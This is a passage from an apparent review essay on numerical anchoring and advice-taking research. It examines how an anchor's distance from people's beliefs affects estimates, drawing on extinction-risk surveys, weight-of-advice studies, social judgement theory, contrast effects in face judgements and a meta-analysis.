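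Comparing the two student experiments is fairer and shows a difference in the same direction. The index was 0.60 with anchors of 30 and 70, and the slope was 0.31 with anchors spread over the whole scale. The margin of error for this difference is about 0.32, so chance could explain it. It could also be because the students in 1993 didn't see where their anchor came from and could take it as a hint, while those in 1996 got theirs from their own social security number.

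Very few probability experiments can reveal a curve in the relationship between an anchor's distance from belief and its effect. Of these, only the election experiment used more than a handful of anchors, and only the nuclear war surveys included people who saw no anchor. Neither establishes whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or declines as the distance increases.

### Estimates of very small risks

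Distances in log-odds can be much greater at the lower end of the scale, and a survey about human extinction shows how far answers can move there. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours with the institute's research director, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent.

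The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

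The estimate of total extinction risk fell by just under 5 percentage points, less than any of the gaps in the anchoring experiments with doctors, patients or students who wrote no opposing reason. But it fell by a factor of 750,000, or 13.6 units in log-odds, while anchors of 1 and 99 per cent are only 9.2 units apart.

The follow-up survey added examples of tiny probabilities and also replaced percentages with a 1-in-X format, so the fall may not be due to anchoring on the examples alone. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, which makes 1% their lowest likely answer above zero. In the 1-in-X format, each zero added to X makes the probability ten times smaller.

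Some people still give very small probabilities when asked for a percentage. Karger reports that experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004 per cent. But these respondents had expert knowledge or practice in forecasting, and they could start from the historical frequency of asteroid impacts.

A rough calculation suggests that the examples alone would not have had such a large effect on answers in percentages. Suppose people believed the probability was 5 per cent and treated 1 in 10 million as an anchor, which pulled their estimates as strongly, in log-odds, as the anchors in Brewer and colleagues' experiments did. Their estimates would fall to between 0.4 and 1 per cent, still at least 60,000 times the follow-up median.

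The result is very different if the anchor acts on X instead. A belief of 5 per cent is 1 in 20, so X starts at 20. The patients' anchoring index in points was 24 per cent, and moving X that proportion of the way from 20 to 10 million gives an answer of about 1 in 2.4 million. The examples and the format may therefore have had a much larger effect together than either would have had alone.

Even this doesn't fully explain the median of 1 in 15 million, because it lies beyond the 1 in 10 million example, and an anchor normally pulls estimates towards itself, not past itself. Many people may have used the examples to learn what small probabilities mean. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a newborn becoming president has a good reason to choose a number smaller than 1 in 10 million. Such reasoning also lowers answers, but it is different from drifting towards an arbitrary number.

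An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or as 1 in X, with or without examples. Showing some people only common events, such as a die landing on five, would test whether the probabilities of the example events matter. The percentage format may have raised the 5 per cent estimate, so that estimate is not a neutral measure of prior belief.

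Karger says in the interview that the institute doesn't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer is between 20 and 80 per cent. In that range, differences in percentage points and in log-odds are nearly proportional. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, says that people often treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them.

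One method Morris suggests is to give people a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and ask whether the risk they are judging is higher or lower. This is the comparative question used in the standard anchoring procedure, so the comparison value could shift people's estimates. An experiment could measure that shift over a range of 11.5 log-odds units by randomly assigning people values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. Estimates from a group that answered in the same format without a comparison value would provide the measure of prior belief.

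## Studies that record each person's belief first

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers inferred what people believed from the answers of others who saw no anchor. Psychologists who study advice instead ask each person for an estimate before showing them a second number.

### Estimate, see a number, revise

In a typical advice experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final one. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, traces this design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. Researchers usually ask about quantities such as the calories in a food, the dates of historical events or the distances between cities, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*.

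The standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In these studies, the proportional pull is the shift from a person's first estimate divided by the anchor's distance from that estimate, and both are known for every answer. Someone who first estimates 1905, sees an anchor of 1830 and then answers 1885 has moved 20 of a possible 75 years, a weight of 0.27. Using each person's own estimate also avoids labelling an anchor as high when it is below that person's belief, which can happen when a calibration group supplies the baseline.

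The ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. If someone starts at 1850 and ends at 1855, the weight is 0.1 if the advice was 1900 but 2.5 if it was 1852. To handle such cases, researchers often set weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0, which also hides any movement away from the advice.

Cutting off the weights in this way can make the weight on advice appear to fall steeply with distance even when people ignore the advice. Suppose their second answer is randomly five years above or below their first. If the advice is five years away, half the weights are 1 and half are −1, which the cut-off raises to 0, so the average is 0.5. If the advice is 50 years away, the weights are 0.1 and −0.1, and the average after the cut-off is 0.05.

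### Near, intermediate and far advice

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) tested the effect of distance with questions about the dates of events in the last 300 years. Students answered all the questions once, then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

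In Yaniv's second study, 48 students received real advice from a pool of 120 earlier answers to each question. The computer ranked those answers by their distance from the student's own answer and selected the one at the 20th, 55th or 90th percentile, which was on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the third study, with 76 students, the computer generated the advice by adding 15 to 20, 40 to 45 or 70 to 75 years to the student's answer, or subtracting them from it.

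Yaniv split each sample in half by the accuracy of the first answers. The table gives the average weight for each half, followed by the approximate shift, which is the average weight times the average distance.

| Students | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, more accurate | 0.33 (8 years) | 0.27 (14 years) | 0.17 (16 years) |
| Study 2, less accurate | 0.44 (11 years) | 0.53 (27 years) | 0.49 (46 years) |
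| Study 3, more accurate | 0.31 (5 years) | 0.28 (12 years) | 0.23 (17 years) |
| Study 3, less accurate | 0.38 (7 years) | 0.34 (15 years) | 0.30 (22 years) |

Yaniv concludes that the weight of advice declines with distance, but the shift in people's estimates still grew with distance in all four groups. Among the more accurate students in Study 3, the weight fell by a quarter between near and far advice, while the shift tripled. The shifts are more reliable for Study 3 than for Study 2, because the distances within each category were almost equal in Study 3 but varied from person to person in Study 2.

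The shift can keep growing over a wide range of distances even as the weight falls. If the weight falls in a straight line with distance *d*, as *b* − *cd*, then the shift is *bd* − *cd*², which peaks at *d* = *b*/(2*c*). A straight line through the three weights for the more accurate students in Study 3 puts that peak at about 115 years, well beyond the most distant advice they saw. The same calculation for Study 2 gives about 84 years, so there the shift may have stopped growing within the tested range.

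Students gave more weight to invented advice that pointed towards the correct date. At the intermediate distance, the more accurate students gave this advice a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.23 for advice that pointed away. Yaniv suggests that they could recall more facts supporting advice in the correct direction. This resembles selective accessibility, but people might also move towards the truth when they reconsider a question without any advice. At every distance, half of the invented advice pointed towards the correct date and half pointed away, so the effect of any such movement should roughly cancel out in the table's averages.

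### Advice in steps of 5 per cent

Three categories of distance can't show much about the shape of a curve. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) therefore varied the distance in small steps in six experiments with 344 participants in total. In the first, 27 students estimated the flight distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. The computer generated advice 5 to 75 per cent above or below each first estimate, in steps of 5 percentage points, and attributed it to someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study. Later experiments also used calories and historical dates, and some extended the range to 150 per cent.

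In all six, the weight rose steeply over the first few steps and then declined slowly. Across the combined data, the fitted curve peaked at a distance of about 64 per cent. The next table shows the weights this curve implies and the resulting shifts. It omits an intercept too small to distinguish from zero. The rate of decline was calculated from the position of the peak because the published coefficient is heavily rounded.

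| Distance of advice (% of first estimate) | Weight of advice | Shift (% of first estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 40 |

(For the experiment on dates, the percentages refer to the average deviation of answers in a pretest, since a percentage of the year 1850 means little.)

As the distance increases from 64 to 150 per cent, the weight falls slightly while the shift doubles. When Schultze and colleagues analysed the shift directly, it grew roughly linearly with distance in most of the experiments. In the sixth experiment, with 98 participants, growth clearly slowed at larger distances but did not reverse. The formula behind the table implies that the shift would peak at about 200 per cent, but no participant saw advice that far away.

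The rise in weight is much better established than the decline. Schultze and colleagues split the combined data at the peak and fitted a straight line to each part. The upward slope below the peak was highly significant, but the downward slope above it was not significant (p = 0.125). When they analysed the six experiments separately, the decline was significant in three.

Near advice had a low average weight mainly because people often kept their first answer. In the first experiment, they did so about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was nearest. If four out of five people don't move and the average weight is 0.15, the fifth must have moved about three quarters of the way to the advice, so the average describes almost nobody. This pattern also rules out random variation in the second answer as the main influence on these weights, because that would make the weight of near advice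 too high.

People's confidence, rated on a seven-point scale, rose most when the advice was close to their own answer. In the first experiment, the gain disappeared once the advice was 35 to 40 per cent away from that answer. A small shift in someone's answer can therefore mean that they took the advice as confirmation.

Schultze and colleagues argue that Yaniv missed the initial rise because he used broad categories. In Study 3, his near advice was at least 15 years away and the average error of students' first answers was 66 years, so he had little chance of seeing the rise. But the broad categories don't explain why his weights fell as much as they did. If 66 years corresponds to 100 per cent on the scale for dates, the combined curve predicts weights of about 0.29, 0.32 and 0.30 at his three distances, whereas he found about 0.35, 0.31 and 0.27, averaged over both groups.

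A later study, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, also found a curved relation between distance and weight. Far advice received less weight than near advice but produced larger shifts. Other information available to participants changed how the weight varied with distance, but not how the shift did.

None of this advice was as extreme as an impossible anchor. Yaniv's far advice in Study 2 came from real answers, and in Schultze's experiment on dates the advice's distance was at most one and a half times the average deviation in the pretest. The advice results therefore cover only believable anchors. They are consistent with Mussweiler and Strack's finding that estimates rose with plausible anchors, but they can't show whether the effect levels off for impossible ones.

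Neither Yaniv nor Schultze's team asked for probabilities. For probabilities, how the weight of advice changes with distance can depend on the scale used to calculate it. For Anna, the invented person from the previous section, the weight is 0.20 at every distance when calculated in percentage points, but in log-odds it falls from 0.28 for advice of 30 per cent to 0.18 for advice of 99 per cent.

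### The same number as advice or as an anchor

Advice differs from an arbitrary anchor because it comes from someone who may know the answer. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) isolated this difference in four experiments by presenting the same number either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight, but the anchors still influenced their final answers. People's confidence was related to how much they changed their estimates only when they thought the number was advice, which suggests that they didn't regard the anchors as informative. Attributing the advice to a computer instead of a person made no difference.

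These experiments support treating advice and anchoring as related effects, in which a number influences judgements even without a credible source and credibility adds to that influence. However, they compare only the overall strength of the two effects, so they don't show whether both vary with distance from belief in the same way.

Advice taking and anchoring also differ in how consistently they appear in the same person. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß reanalysed three published experiments with 344 people in total. Individual scores were highly reliable for advice taking but not at all reliable for anchoring. Differences between the experiments, such as how informative the numbers were, could not fully explain this. Some people may consistently trust or distrust advisers without being equally open to influence from arbitrary numbers. A researcher is therefore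 more likely to get a meaningful curve for one person with advice than with anchors.

Dowd (2009) combined the advice design with the standard anchoring procedure in a master's thesis at Wake Forest University, *Source Credibility and Similarity of Self-Generated and Externally-Provided Anchors Predicts Final Responses*. The 214 students first estimated the total length of a flight with several stops. A computer then generated an anchor 7 or 35 per cent above or below each student's answer and attributed it to a final-year student of either geography or fine arts. Participants said whether the true distance was more or less than the anchor, then gave a final estimate. Each did this for two flights, once with a high anchor and once with a low one.

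Dowd concludes that anchors closer to a person's own estimate had stronger effects. Average final estimates after high and low anchors differed by about 1,190 miles when the anchors were 7 per cent away from the person's own estimate, and by about 460 miles when they were 35 per cent away. But these averages are statistically adjusted to compare people as if they had seen the same anchors, and that adjustment alone can produce the result.

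Suppose two people see an anchor of 3,000 miles and both move 30 per cent of the way towards it. The first starts at about 2,800 miles, so the anchor is 7 per cent above their initial estimate, and ends at about 2,860. The second starts at about 2,220, so the anchor is 35 per cent above their initial estimate, and ends at about 2,460. The first person's final answer is closer to the anchor, although both gave it the same weight and the second moved four times as far. Dowd acknowledges that the choice of adjustment is open to criticism but defends it as conservative, though in this example it favours the hypothesis.

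The comparison between sources avoids this problem, because anchors from both were equally far from people's own estimates. After high anchors, final estimates were about 350 miles higher if the number came from a geography student than if it came from a fine arts student. After low anchors, they were about 320 miles lower. The direction makes sense, but some of the differences are hard to believe. Dowd's averages imply that the source changed estimates by more than 220 miles even when the anchor was only 7 per cent away. Final estimates averaged around 2,700 miles, so a 7 per cent distance is only about 190 miles. Some people would have had to move past the anchor or away from it to produce such a difference.

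### Good reasons to discount distant advice

When two people give very different answers, at least one of them must be badly wrong. People who know the subject can reasonably give less weight to advice that is far from their own answer, because the adviser is more likely to be the one who is wrong. Someone who was only guessing has more reason to doubt their own answer.

Yaniv's second study fits this reasoning. The more accurate students gave advice far from their own estimates a weight of 0.17, and the less accurate students gave it 0.49. Using real advice cut the less accurate students' average error from 64 to 47 years, but the more accurate students' error fell only from 35 to 33. In the third study, which used made-up advice generated by a computer, neither group improved significantly.

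A declining weight can therefore come from a sensible judgement about the source, as it did for the reasoner in the earlier illustration who was unsure whether an anchor was informative. It is not necessarily evidence of how an arbitrary number affects people, because a number from a wheel of fortune is equally uninformative at any distance from their belief.

One result from Schultze and colleagues fits this explanation poorly. If people discount distant advice because they doubt the adviser, they should start discounting it at shorter distances when they trust the adviser less. In the third experiment, 39 students received advice from someone who had supposedly ranked either 7th or 78th out of 100. They gave the weaker adviser about 11 percentage points less weight overall, but the weight declined significantly with distance only for the stronger adviser. The weight given to the weaker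 adviser had less room to fall, and the evidence that the effect of distance differed between advisers was inconclusive (p = 0.073). The fourth experiment, with 104 students, found no such difference.

### Does the first answer change the second?

Writing down an estimate may commit people to it or give them a second anchor, and either could make the next number less influential. Comparing Yaniv's first study with ordinary anchoring experiments gives weak support for this. The average weight of advice in Yaniv's study was only 0.27, while anchors had a proportional pull of 0.58 and 0.68 on estimates of the Mississippi's length. Hütter and Fiedler found that arbitrary anchors have less influence than advice when the design is the same, so something else about the experiments must explain why the anchors had more. It could be the first estimate, but it could also be the questions, since few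 people have much idea how long the Mississippi is.

More direct evidence is mixed. In a pilot study, Dowd found no difference in final answers to 12 anchoring questions between people who had stated their own estimate first and people who had not, though this is weak evidence that no difference exists. In the five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw the advice before forming an opinion gave fewer answers close to it than people who had estimated first, which is the opposite of what commitment to a first answer should produce.

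Yaniv also doubts that commitment explains why people favour their own estimates. He notes that commitment usually arises under certain conditions, such as when being inconsistent has serious consequences, but his students faced no penalty for changing their answers. He thinks people trust their own answer more because they know the reasons behind it. Treffenstädt reviews the related idea that the first estimate acts as an anchor, and concludes that studies comparing the explanations have supported this one less than the others.

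People in these experiments usually know that advice is coming, so they may treat their first answer as provisional. Rebholz and Hütter (2022) found that people gave unexpected advice less weight in experiments where the same person sometimes expected advice and sometimes did not. People seldom expect the anchors they meet in ordinary life, and may hold more settled beliefs than participants who have just typed in a first guess.

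## When distant anchors lose their pull or push estimates away

Psychologists sometimes call distant anchors "weaker", which can mean any of three results. Suppose people believe that a river is 1,000 kilometres long, and an anchor of 1,500 raises their estimates to 1,200. If an anchor of 4,000 raises them to 1,300, the shift has grown, but the proportional pull (the shift divided by the anchor's distance from the belief) has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. If the anchor of 4,000 raises estimates only to 1,100, the shift itself has shrunk. If it lowers them to 950, the effect has reversed, which is called contrast.

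Distant anchors often pull estimates across a smaller fraction of the distance to the anchor, as very high anchors did in the lottery experiments. Less often, they shift estimates by a smaller total amount than closer anchors do, or push estimates away, which is called contrast. Much of the evidence for these two rarer effects comes from research on persuasion and on how people compare objects.

### Messages that ask for too much

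Persuasion researchers call anchor distance "message discrepancy", which Huang (2020), in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, defines as the difference between the position a message advocates and the receiver's initial belief.

In their social judgement theory, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that each person has a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions that person finds acceptable. Within this range, a message changes belief more as the discrepancy between it and the person's own position grows. Once a message moves far into the positions the person rejects, its influence shrinks.

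The latitude of acceptance resembles the plausible range in the theory of insufficient adjustment. In that theory, however, people who reject an anchor still stop at the nearest edge of the range, so the shift stays at its maximum, whereas in social judgement theory people who reject a message have less reason to change their position at all.

A weighted average can produce the rise and fall:

new belief = (w₀ × old belief + w × message) / (w₀ + w)

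Here *w*₀ is the weight of the old belief and *w* the weight of the message. With constant weights, the equation gives the same straight line as numeric priming. But the message might instead start with the same weight as the belief and lose half of it with every 10 years of distance. Someone who thinks a crime deserves 10 years in prison would then move by 3.3 years after a recommendation of 20 years, by 4.0 after 30, by 2.4 after 50 and by only 0.3 after 90.

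Huang tested whether discrepancy reduces a message's weight or leads people to reinterpret an extreme message as a milder one, for example by treating a demand for 50 years in prison as a request for 30. Discrepancy might also have both effects, or neither. In an experiment with 448 online participants, Huang varied the prison sentence that a message advocated and the upper limit of the sentences that participants had in mind. The model in which discrepancy reduces only the message's weight fitted the results best.

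If people give less weight to a more distant message, that can explain why their beliefs shift less toward it, but not contrast, where their beliefs shift away from it. As long as both weights are positive, the weighted average lies between the old belief and the message. To move away from the message, people must do something more, such as think of objections that give them new reasons to believe the opposite. But objections don't always cause contrast. In the experiment on sending troops to Yugoslavia, writing down a reason against the anchor removed about three quarters of its effect but did not reverse it.

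### Attitude research applied to anchors

In 2001 Duane Wegener, Richard Petty, Brian Detweiler-Bedell and Blair Jarvis applied this reasoning to anchoring. They argued that an extreme anchor, like an extreme message, can move people less than a moderate one, and their experiments supported this. This is a stronger claim than saying that the shift shrinks as a proportion of the anchor's distance, because the total shift is smaller too. But an anchor can lose influence and still attract estimates, so the result isn't evidence of contrast.

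The finding appears to conflict with the plateau Mussweiler and Strack reported the same year, and even more with their theory. Strack and Mussweiler predicted that an anchor outside the possible range would produce more assimilation than a plausible one, and their 1997 results tended in that direction.

Both sets of results could be correct if the "moderate" anchors lay at different distances. Strack and Mussweiler put their plausible anchors about one standard deviation from the calibration mean. Suppose the shift is 0.3 standard deviations for an anchor at that distance, 0.8 for an anchor three standard deviations away, and 0.5 for an anchor ten away. An experimenter who compared one with ten would conclude that extreme anchors are stronger, while one who compared three with ten would conclude that they are weaker. An experiment would need all three distances to show that the effect rises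 and then falls.

In *Elaboration and numerical anchoring*, Wegener, Blankenship and colleagues (2010) argue that people can reach the same anchored estimate with or without careful thought, but that careful thought makes the effect last longer. According to Pentz (2014), in *Attitudinal Effects on Numerical Anchoring*, a 2008 study by the same group found that anchoring effects produced by careful thought did last longer, and that they better withstood later attempts to change people's answers.

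One way to test the persuasion account is to compare people who have the time and motivation to consider an extreme anchor with people who are distracted. Thinking of objections takes some effort, so the anchor should lose more influence in the first group. Distracted people might accept it as a simple cue. If extreme anchors were equally weak in both groups, counter-arguing would be a poor explanation for their weakness.

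Petty, Detweiler-Bedell and colleagues (2010), in a reply also titled *Elaboration and numerical anchoring*, report that all three published commentaries questioned whether the evidence from attitude research addressed the processes behind anchoring. In one commentary, Shane Frederick and others proposed that anchoring never depends on careful thought. Petty and colleagues reject this, arguing that a simple association can contribute to an otherwise thoughtful judgement.

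Pentz, who worked in Wegener's laboratory, describes earlier data from the lab that fit the persuasion account. A high anchor for civilian casualties in Iraq influenced opponents of the war more than it influenced supporters. People may resist numbers that don't suit their attitudes, as they resist unwelcome messages. But opponents probably believed casualties were higher to begin with, so the anchor was closer to their belief. They may also have known more facts that supported a high figure.

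To separate attitudes from knowledge, Pentz tried to make students like certain brands by flashing their names too briefly to read. This worked in two experiments without anchors. In the next two experiments, students compared an object's price with an anchor and then chose one of nine prices. Anchors that matched the intended attitude had no more influence than others, but the test was weak because the flashed names no longer had a detectable effect on the prices students chose.

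The same two experiments happen to show what a change in distance does close to people's beliefs.

| Anchor's distance from calibration mean | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Gap (price steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 4.24 | 4.86 | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation | 3.27 | 4.91 | 1.64 |

Pentz had moved the anchors closer to weaken them, and the gap did shrink. But nearly all of the change came from the low anchors, and each average is based on only about 32 students. These anchors are in the range where every theory allows the shift to grow with distance, so they can't show whether it falls at greater distances.

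### Contrast from weights and health hazards

In the classic demonstration of contrast, published in 1958, Sherif, Daniel Taub and Hovland asked people to lift weights and judge how heavy they were. A reference weight close to the others drew judgements towards it, but a much heavier one made the same weights seem lighter. People were judging a physical sensation and did not have to consider a written number.

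Similar effects occur when people rate social qualities. Strack and Mussweiler cite a 1983 study by Paul Herr and colleagues in which people judged an animal to be more ferocious after thinking of a moderately ferocious animal, but less ferocious after thinking of an extremely ferocious one.

Ratings can show contrast even when beliefs don't change. If someone rates a tiger at the top of a scale, they have to rate a dog lower, even though their idea of the dog hasn't changed. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, consider this a likely explanation of an earlier study in which adding very immoral acts to a list raised people's morality ratings of the other acts. Estimates in kilometres or years leave less room for such changes because these units have fixed meanings.

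Brewer and Chapman's own experiment was closer to the usual anchoring task because participants answered in percentages. First, 295 students rated either two or eight health hazards, such as getting a wart or having back pain. Some rated how likely each hazard was to happen to them in the next year, and others rated how much they could control it. Each student's hazards were either all low or all high on the quality being rated. The students then rated eight moderate hazards, such as catching flu, on either the same quality or the other one.

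Contrast appeared only when students rated eight extreme hazards and then moderate hazards on the same quality. They rated the first moderate hazard 0.69 standard deviations lower after high hazards than after low ones, but the contrast had disappeared by the second moderate hazard. With only two extreme hazards, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations in the other direction. When the quality changed between the two sets, there was no reliable effect.

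The result is hard to reconcile with numeric priming. These students had just written down eight percentages, mostly high or mostly low, and priming should have drawn their next estimate towards those numbers, but the estimate moved away. However, the students had generated the numbers themselves while thinking about different hazards, so they had no reason to treat any of them as a possible answer to the next question.

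The experiment provides little evidence about distance. Brewer and Chapman varied how many hazards the students considered, and did not compare moderately high hazards with extremely high ones. The low hazards in the set of eight also received lower ratings than those in the set of two, so number and extremity changed together. The students judged their personal risk or control, which has no known correct answer for each student.

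### Contrast after a change of target

Strack and Mussweiler's second study is the usual evidence that written numbers can produce contrast. Students compared Antarctica's temperature with −20 or −50°C and then estimated Hawaii's. They also compared Aristotle's year of birth with 90 BC or 600 BC and then estimated Kant's. On both questions, the higher anchor led to lower estimates. When other students estimated the same target they had just compared with the anchor, the higher anchor led to higher estimates, as usual.

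The outcomes were factual estimates, but the anchors were all about one standard deviation from the calibration mean, so they were not far from what people believed about the targets they were compared with. Strack and Mussweiler attribute the contrast to the change of target.

We could also treat the anchors as numbers far from what people believe about the new target. If someone thinks Hawaii's temperature is 25°C, then −20 is 45 degrees too low and −50 is 75 degrees too low. Estimates were higher after −50. This could be contrast, for example if people said 27°C after −20 and 30°C after −50. It could also be a weaker pull from the more distant anchor, for example if they said 20°C after −20 and 24°C after −50. The estimates of Kant's birth are ambiguous in the same way, since both anchors are many centuries too early.

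A group that estimated Hawaii's temperature without an anchor could have shown whether the anchored estimates moved towards the anchors. Comparing two anchored groups normally shows this too, but only if the anchors lie on opposite sides of the belief, which these did not. With eight people in each condition, the result would be uncertain anyway.

### Faces that attract and repel

The most detailed evidence that distance itself can turn assimilation into contrast comes from judgements of faces. *The dynamic interactive pattern of assimilation and contrast* (Barker and Imhoff, 2021) reports eight experiments with 4,304 participants. Barker's doctoral dissertation at the University of Cologne, *A New Standard for Comparison Research* (2020), describes five experiments from this research in detail.

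Participants saw two computer-generated faces and judged one of them, which was always neutral on the trait being tested. The other face varied on that trait from 4 standard deviations below the average to 4 above it, in steps of 0.1. To judge extraversion, for example, participants typed how often the neutral person went out in six months. Barker fitted cubic curves to their answers, as in the later experiments with dots.

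| Trait | Questions used | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1 | 77 | Assimilation, then contrast beyond about 3 standard deviations |
| Trustworthiness | 1 | 156 | Assimilation at all distances |
| Dominance | 1 | 151 | No assimilation; contrast from distant faces |
| Dominance | 6 | 771 | Assimilation, then contrast beyond 2.8 standard deviations |
| Trustworthiness | 6 | 749 | Assimilation, then contrast beyond 3.1 standard deviations |

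With six questions per trait, the curves for dominance and trustworthiness were very similar. The pull towards the second face peaked when that face was between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations from average. The effects were tiny. The coefficients imply a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations towards the second face at the peak, and 0.07 to 0.11 away from it at the greatest distance.

The point where a fitted curve crosses into contrast depends partly on the choice of a cubic, which cannot fall to zero and stay there. Barker also fitted separate straight lines to the nearer and more distant faces. In both of the larger experiments, these lines confirmed that judgements first rose and then fell, but judgements can fall without crossing to the other side of the neutral judgement.

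*Assimilation and Contrast in Spontaneous Comparisons* (Barker, Dotsch and Imhoff, 2020), an earlier set of experiments, used faces 1 and 4 standard deviations from average and doesn't rely on a curve. Judgements of extraversion moved towards the nearer faces and away from the distant ones. Judgements of dominance moved away from both. Judgements of trustworthiness moved towards the nearer faces, and the distant ones had no effect.

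Barker suggests that an average effect of zero can result from two opposite effects. If half of the judgements move towards the second face and half move away by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Similarly, an absurd anchor might have a weak average effect because most people ignored it, or because some moved towards it while others moved away. The spread of estimates would help to tell these apart, since opposite reactions would widen it.

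He also criticises comparison researchers for deciding after the fact what counts as extreme. If researchers find no contrast, a defender of the theory can say the standard wasn't extreme enough, and if they find no assimilation, that the standard was too extreme. Social judgement theory is open to the same criticism when applied to anchors. To test it fairly, an experimenter would have to measure each person's latitude of acceptance beforehand and predict where the shift should start to shrink.

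Barker proposes 3 standard deviations as a rule of thumb for an extreme face. This rule doesn't carry over to anchors, because he measures distance by how much faces vary, while anchoring researchers usually measure it by how much people's estimates vary. Participants also saw another person instead of a proposed answer, then guessed a number for someone they knew nothing about except their face.

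The face experiments raise a problem for selective accessibility. In a version of the theory that Mussweiler published in 2003, people first decide whether the target and the standard are broadly similar. If so, they look for further similarities, which produces assimilation. If not, they look for differences, which produces contrast. Applied directly to anchors, this would mean that a sufficiently absurd number pushes estimates away. Mussweiler and Strack avoid that prediction by assuming that people first replace an impossible anchor with the nearest plausible value. If people don't make that replacement, the theory needs another explanation for why an age of 140 doesn't make Gandhi seem younger.

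### Extreme demands for salaries and damages

Negotiators need to know whether an outrageous demand backfires. In two hiring experiments, participants saw a relevant figure and an implausible one, then decided what salary to offer a candidate. The implausibly high figure influenced their offers even though the relevant figure was a better guide. The second experiment added an even more extreme figure, and participants who saw either high figure made larger offers than those who saw no implausible figure.

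These results are evidence against contrast or a fall to zero in the anchor's effect at the distances tested. They don't establish that the effect levelled off or kept growing, because that would require comparing the effects of the two high figures. If the high figure had raised offers by $5,000 and the extreme one by $2,000, both could have produced higher offers than the control condition even though the effect had passed its peak.

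Participants were also deciding what salary to offer, and there is no correct salary to estimate. Because a candidate's demand can reveal what they expect, participants might raise an offer without changing their view of what the candidate is worth. The size of an offer does not show whether an employer would still want to hire someone who had made an absurd demand.

Damages claims in court have the same structure, since jurors choose an award after hearing what the plaintiff wants. Dowd cites a 1996 study by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein as evidence that anchors affect legal judgements. Its title, *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, describes awards that keep rising with the claim. A lawyer deciding how much to claim would also need to know how much awards rise. If they rose by only a dollar for every extra thousand claimed, asking for more would gain very little and might make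 the plaintiff less credible on other questions, such as who was at fault.

Sentencing experiments measure decisions too, but neither of the demands in the study of judges that Mussweiler and colleagues describe was extreme.

### Do written numbers ever repel estimates?

Weights, animals and faces can push judgements away from themselves when they differ enough from the target. The evidence for this reversal is much weaker when the anchor is a written number that people compare with the target itself.

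A few results look like reversals. In Strack and Mussweiler's third study, six of the eight impossible high anchors led to average estimates above the midpoint of the plausible anchors, as assimilation predicts. The averages for the other two, 140 years for Gandhi and 45°C for the Antarctic, were about 5 years and 7 degrees below the midpoint. With such small groups, one or two exceptions out of eight are unsurprising, and the Gandhi result did not recur in the later American experiment.

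Estimates also moved away from the anchors in the time-pressure experiment on distances between cities. That experiment was much larger, but none of its anchors was impossible and it did not compare moderate anchors with extreme ones. It therefore gives no evidence that the anchors' distance from belief caused the contrast.

*Pushing Away from Representative Advice*, a 2015 paper by Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, found that people gave fewer answers close to the advice if they saw it before forming an opinion. Representative advice is typical of the answers people would give anyway, so it is close to most people's beliefs. If the result has any bearing on distance, it suggests that people sometimes avoid repeating a nearby number, not that they move away from a distant one.

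The dot experiments compare the effects of a number and an object most directly. Without a caption, the second picture pushed estimates away at every distance. When a caption stated the number, the net effect was to pull estimates closer, up to the largest difference tested. The type of standard therefore mattered more than its distance. Even if the direction of the effect changes with distance in judgements of faces, that gives little reason to expect the same for written numbers.

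## What pooled studies show about extreme anchors

Many of the experiments on extreme anchors had fewer than 30 people per group, so a few odd answers could change their results. Pooling studies gives steadier averages. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many studies to a common measure, average them, and check whether studies that used, say, extreme anchors tend to find larger effects.

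In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (*Management Science*, 2026), Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. These comparisons had an average Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), which remained large after they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. If high and low anchors have equally strong effects, each shifts estimates by about 0.4 standard deviations.

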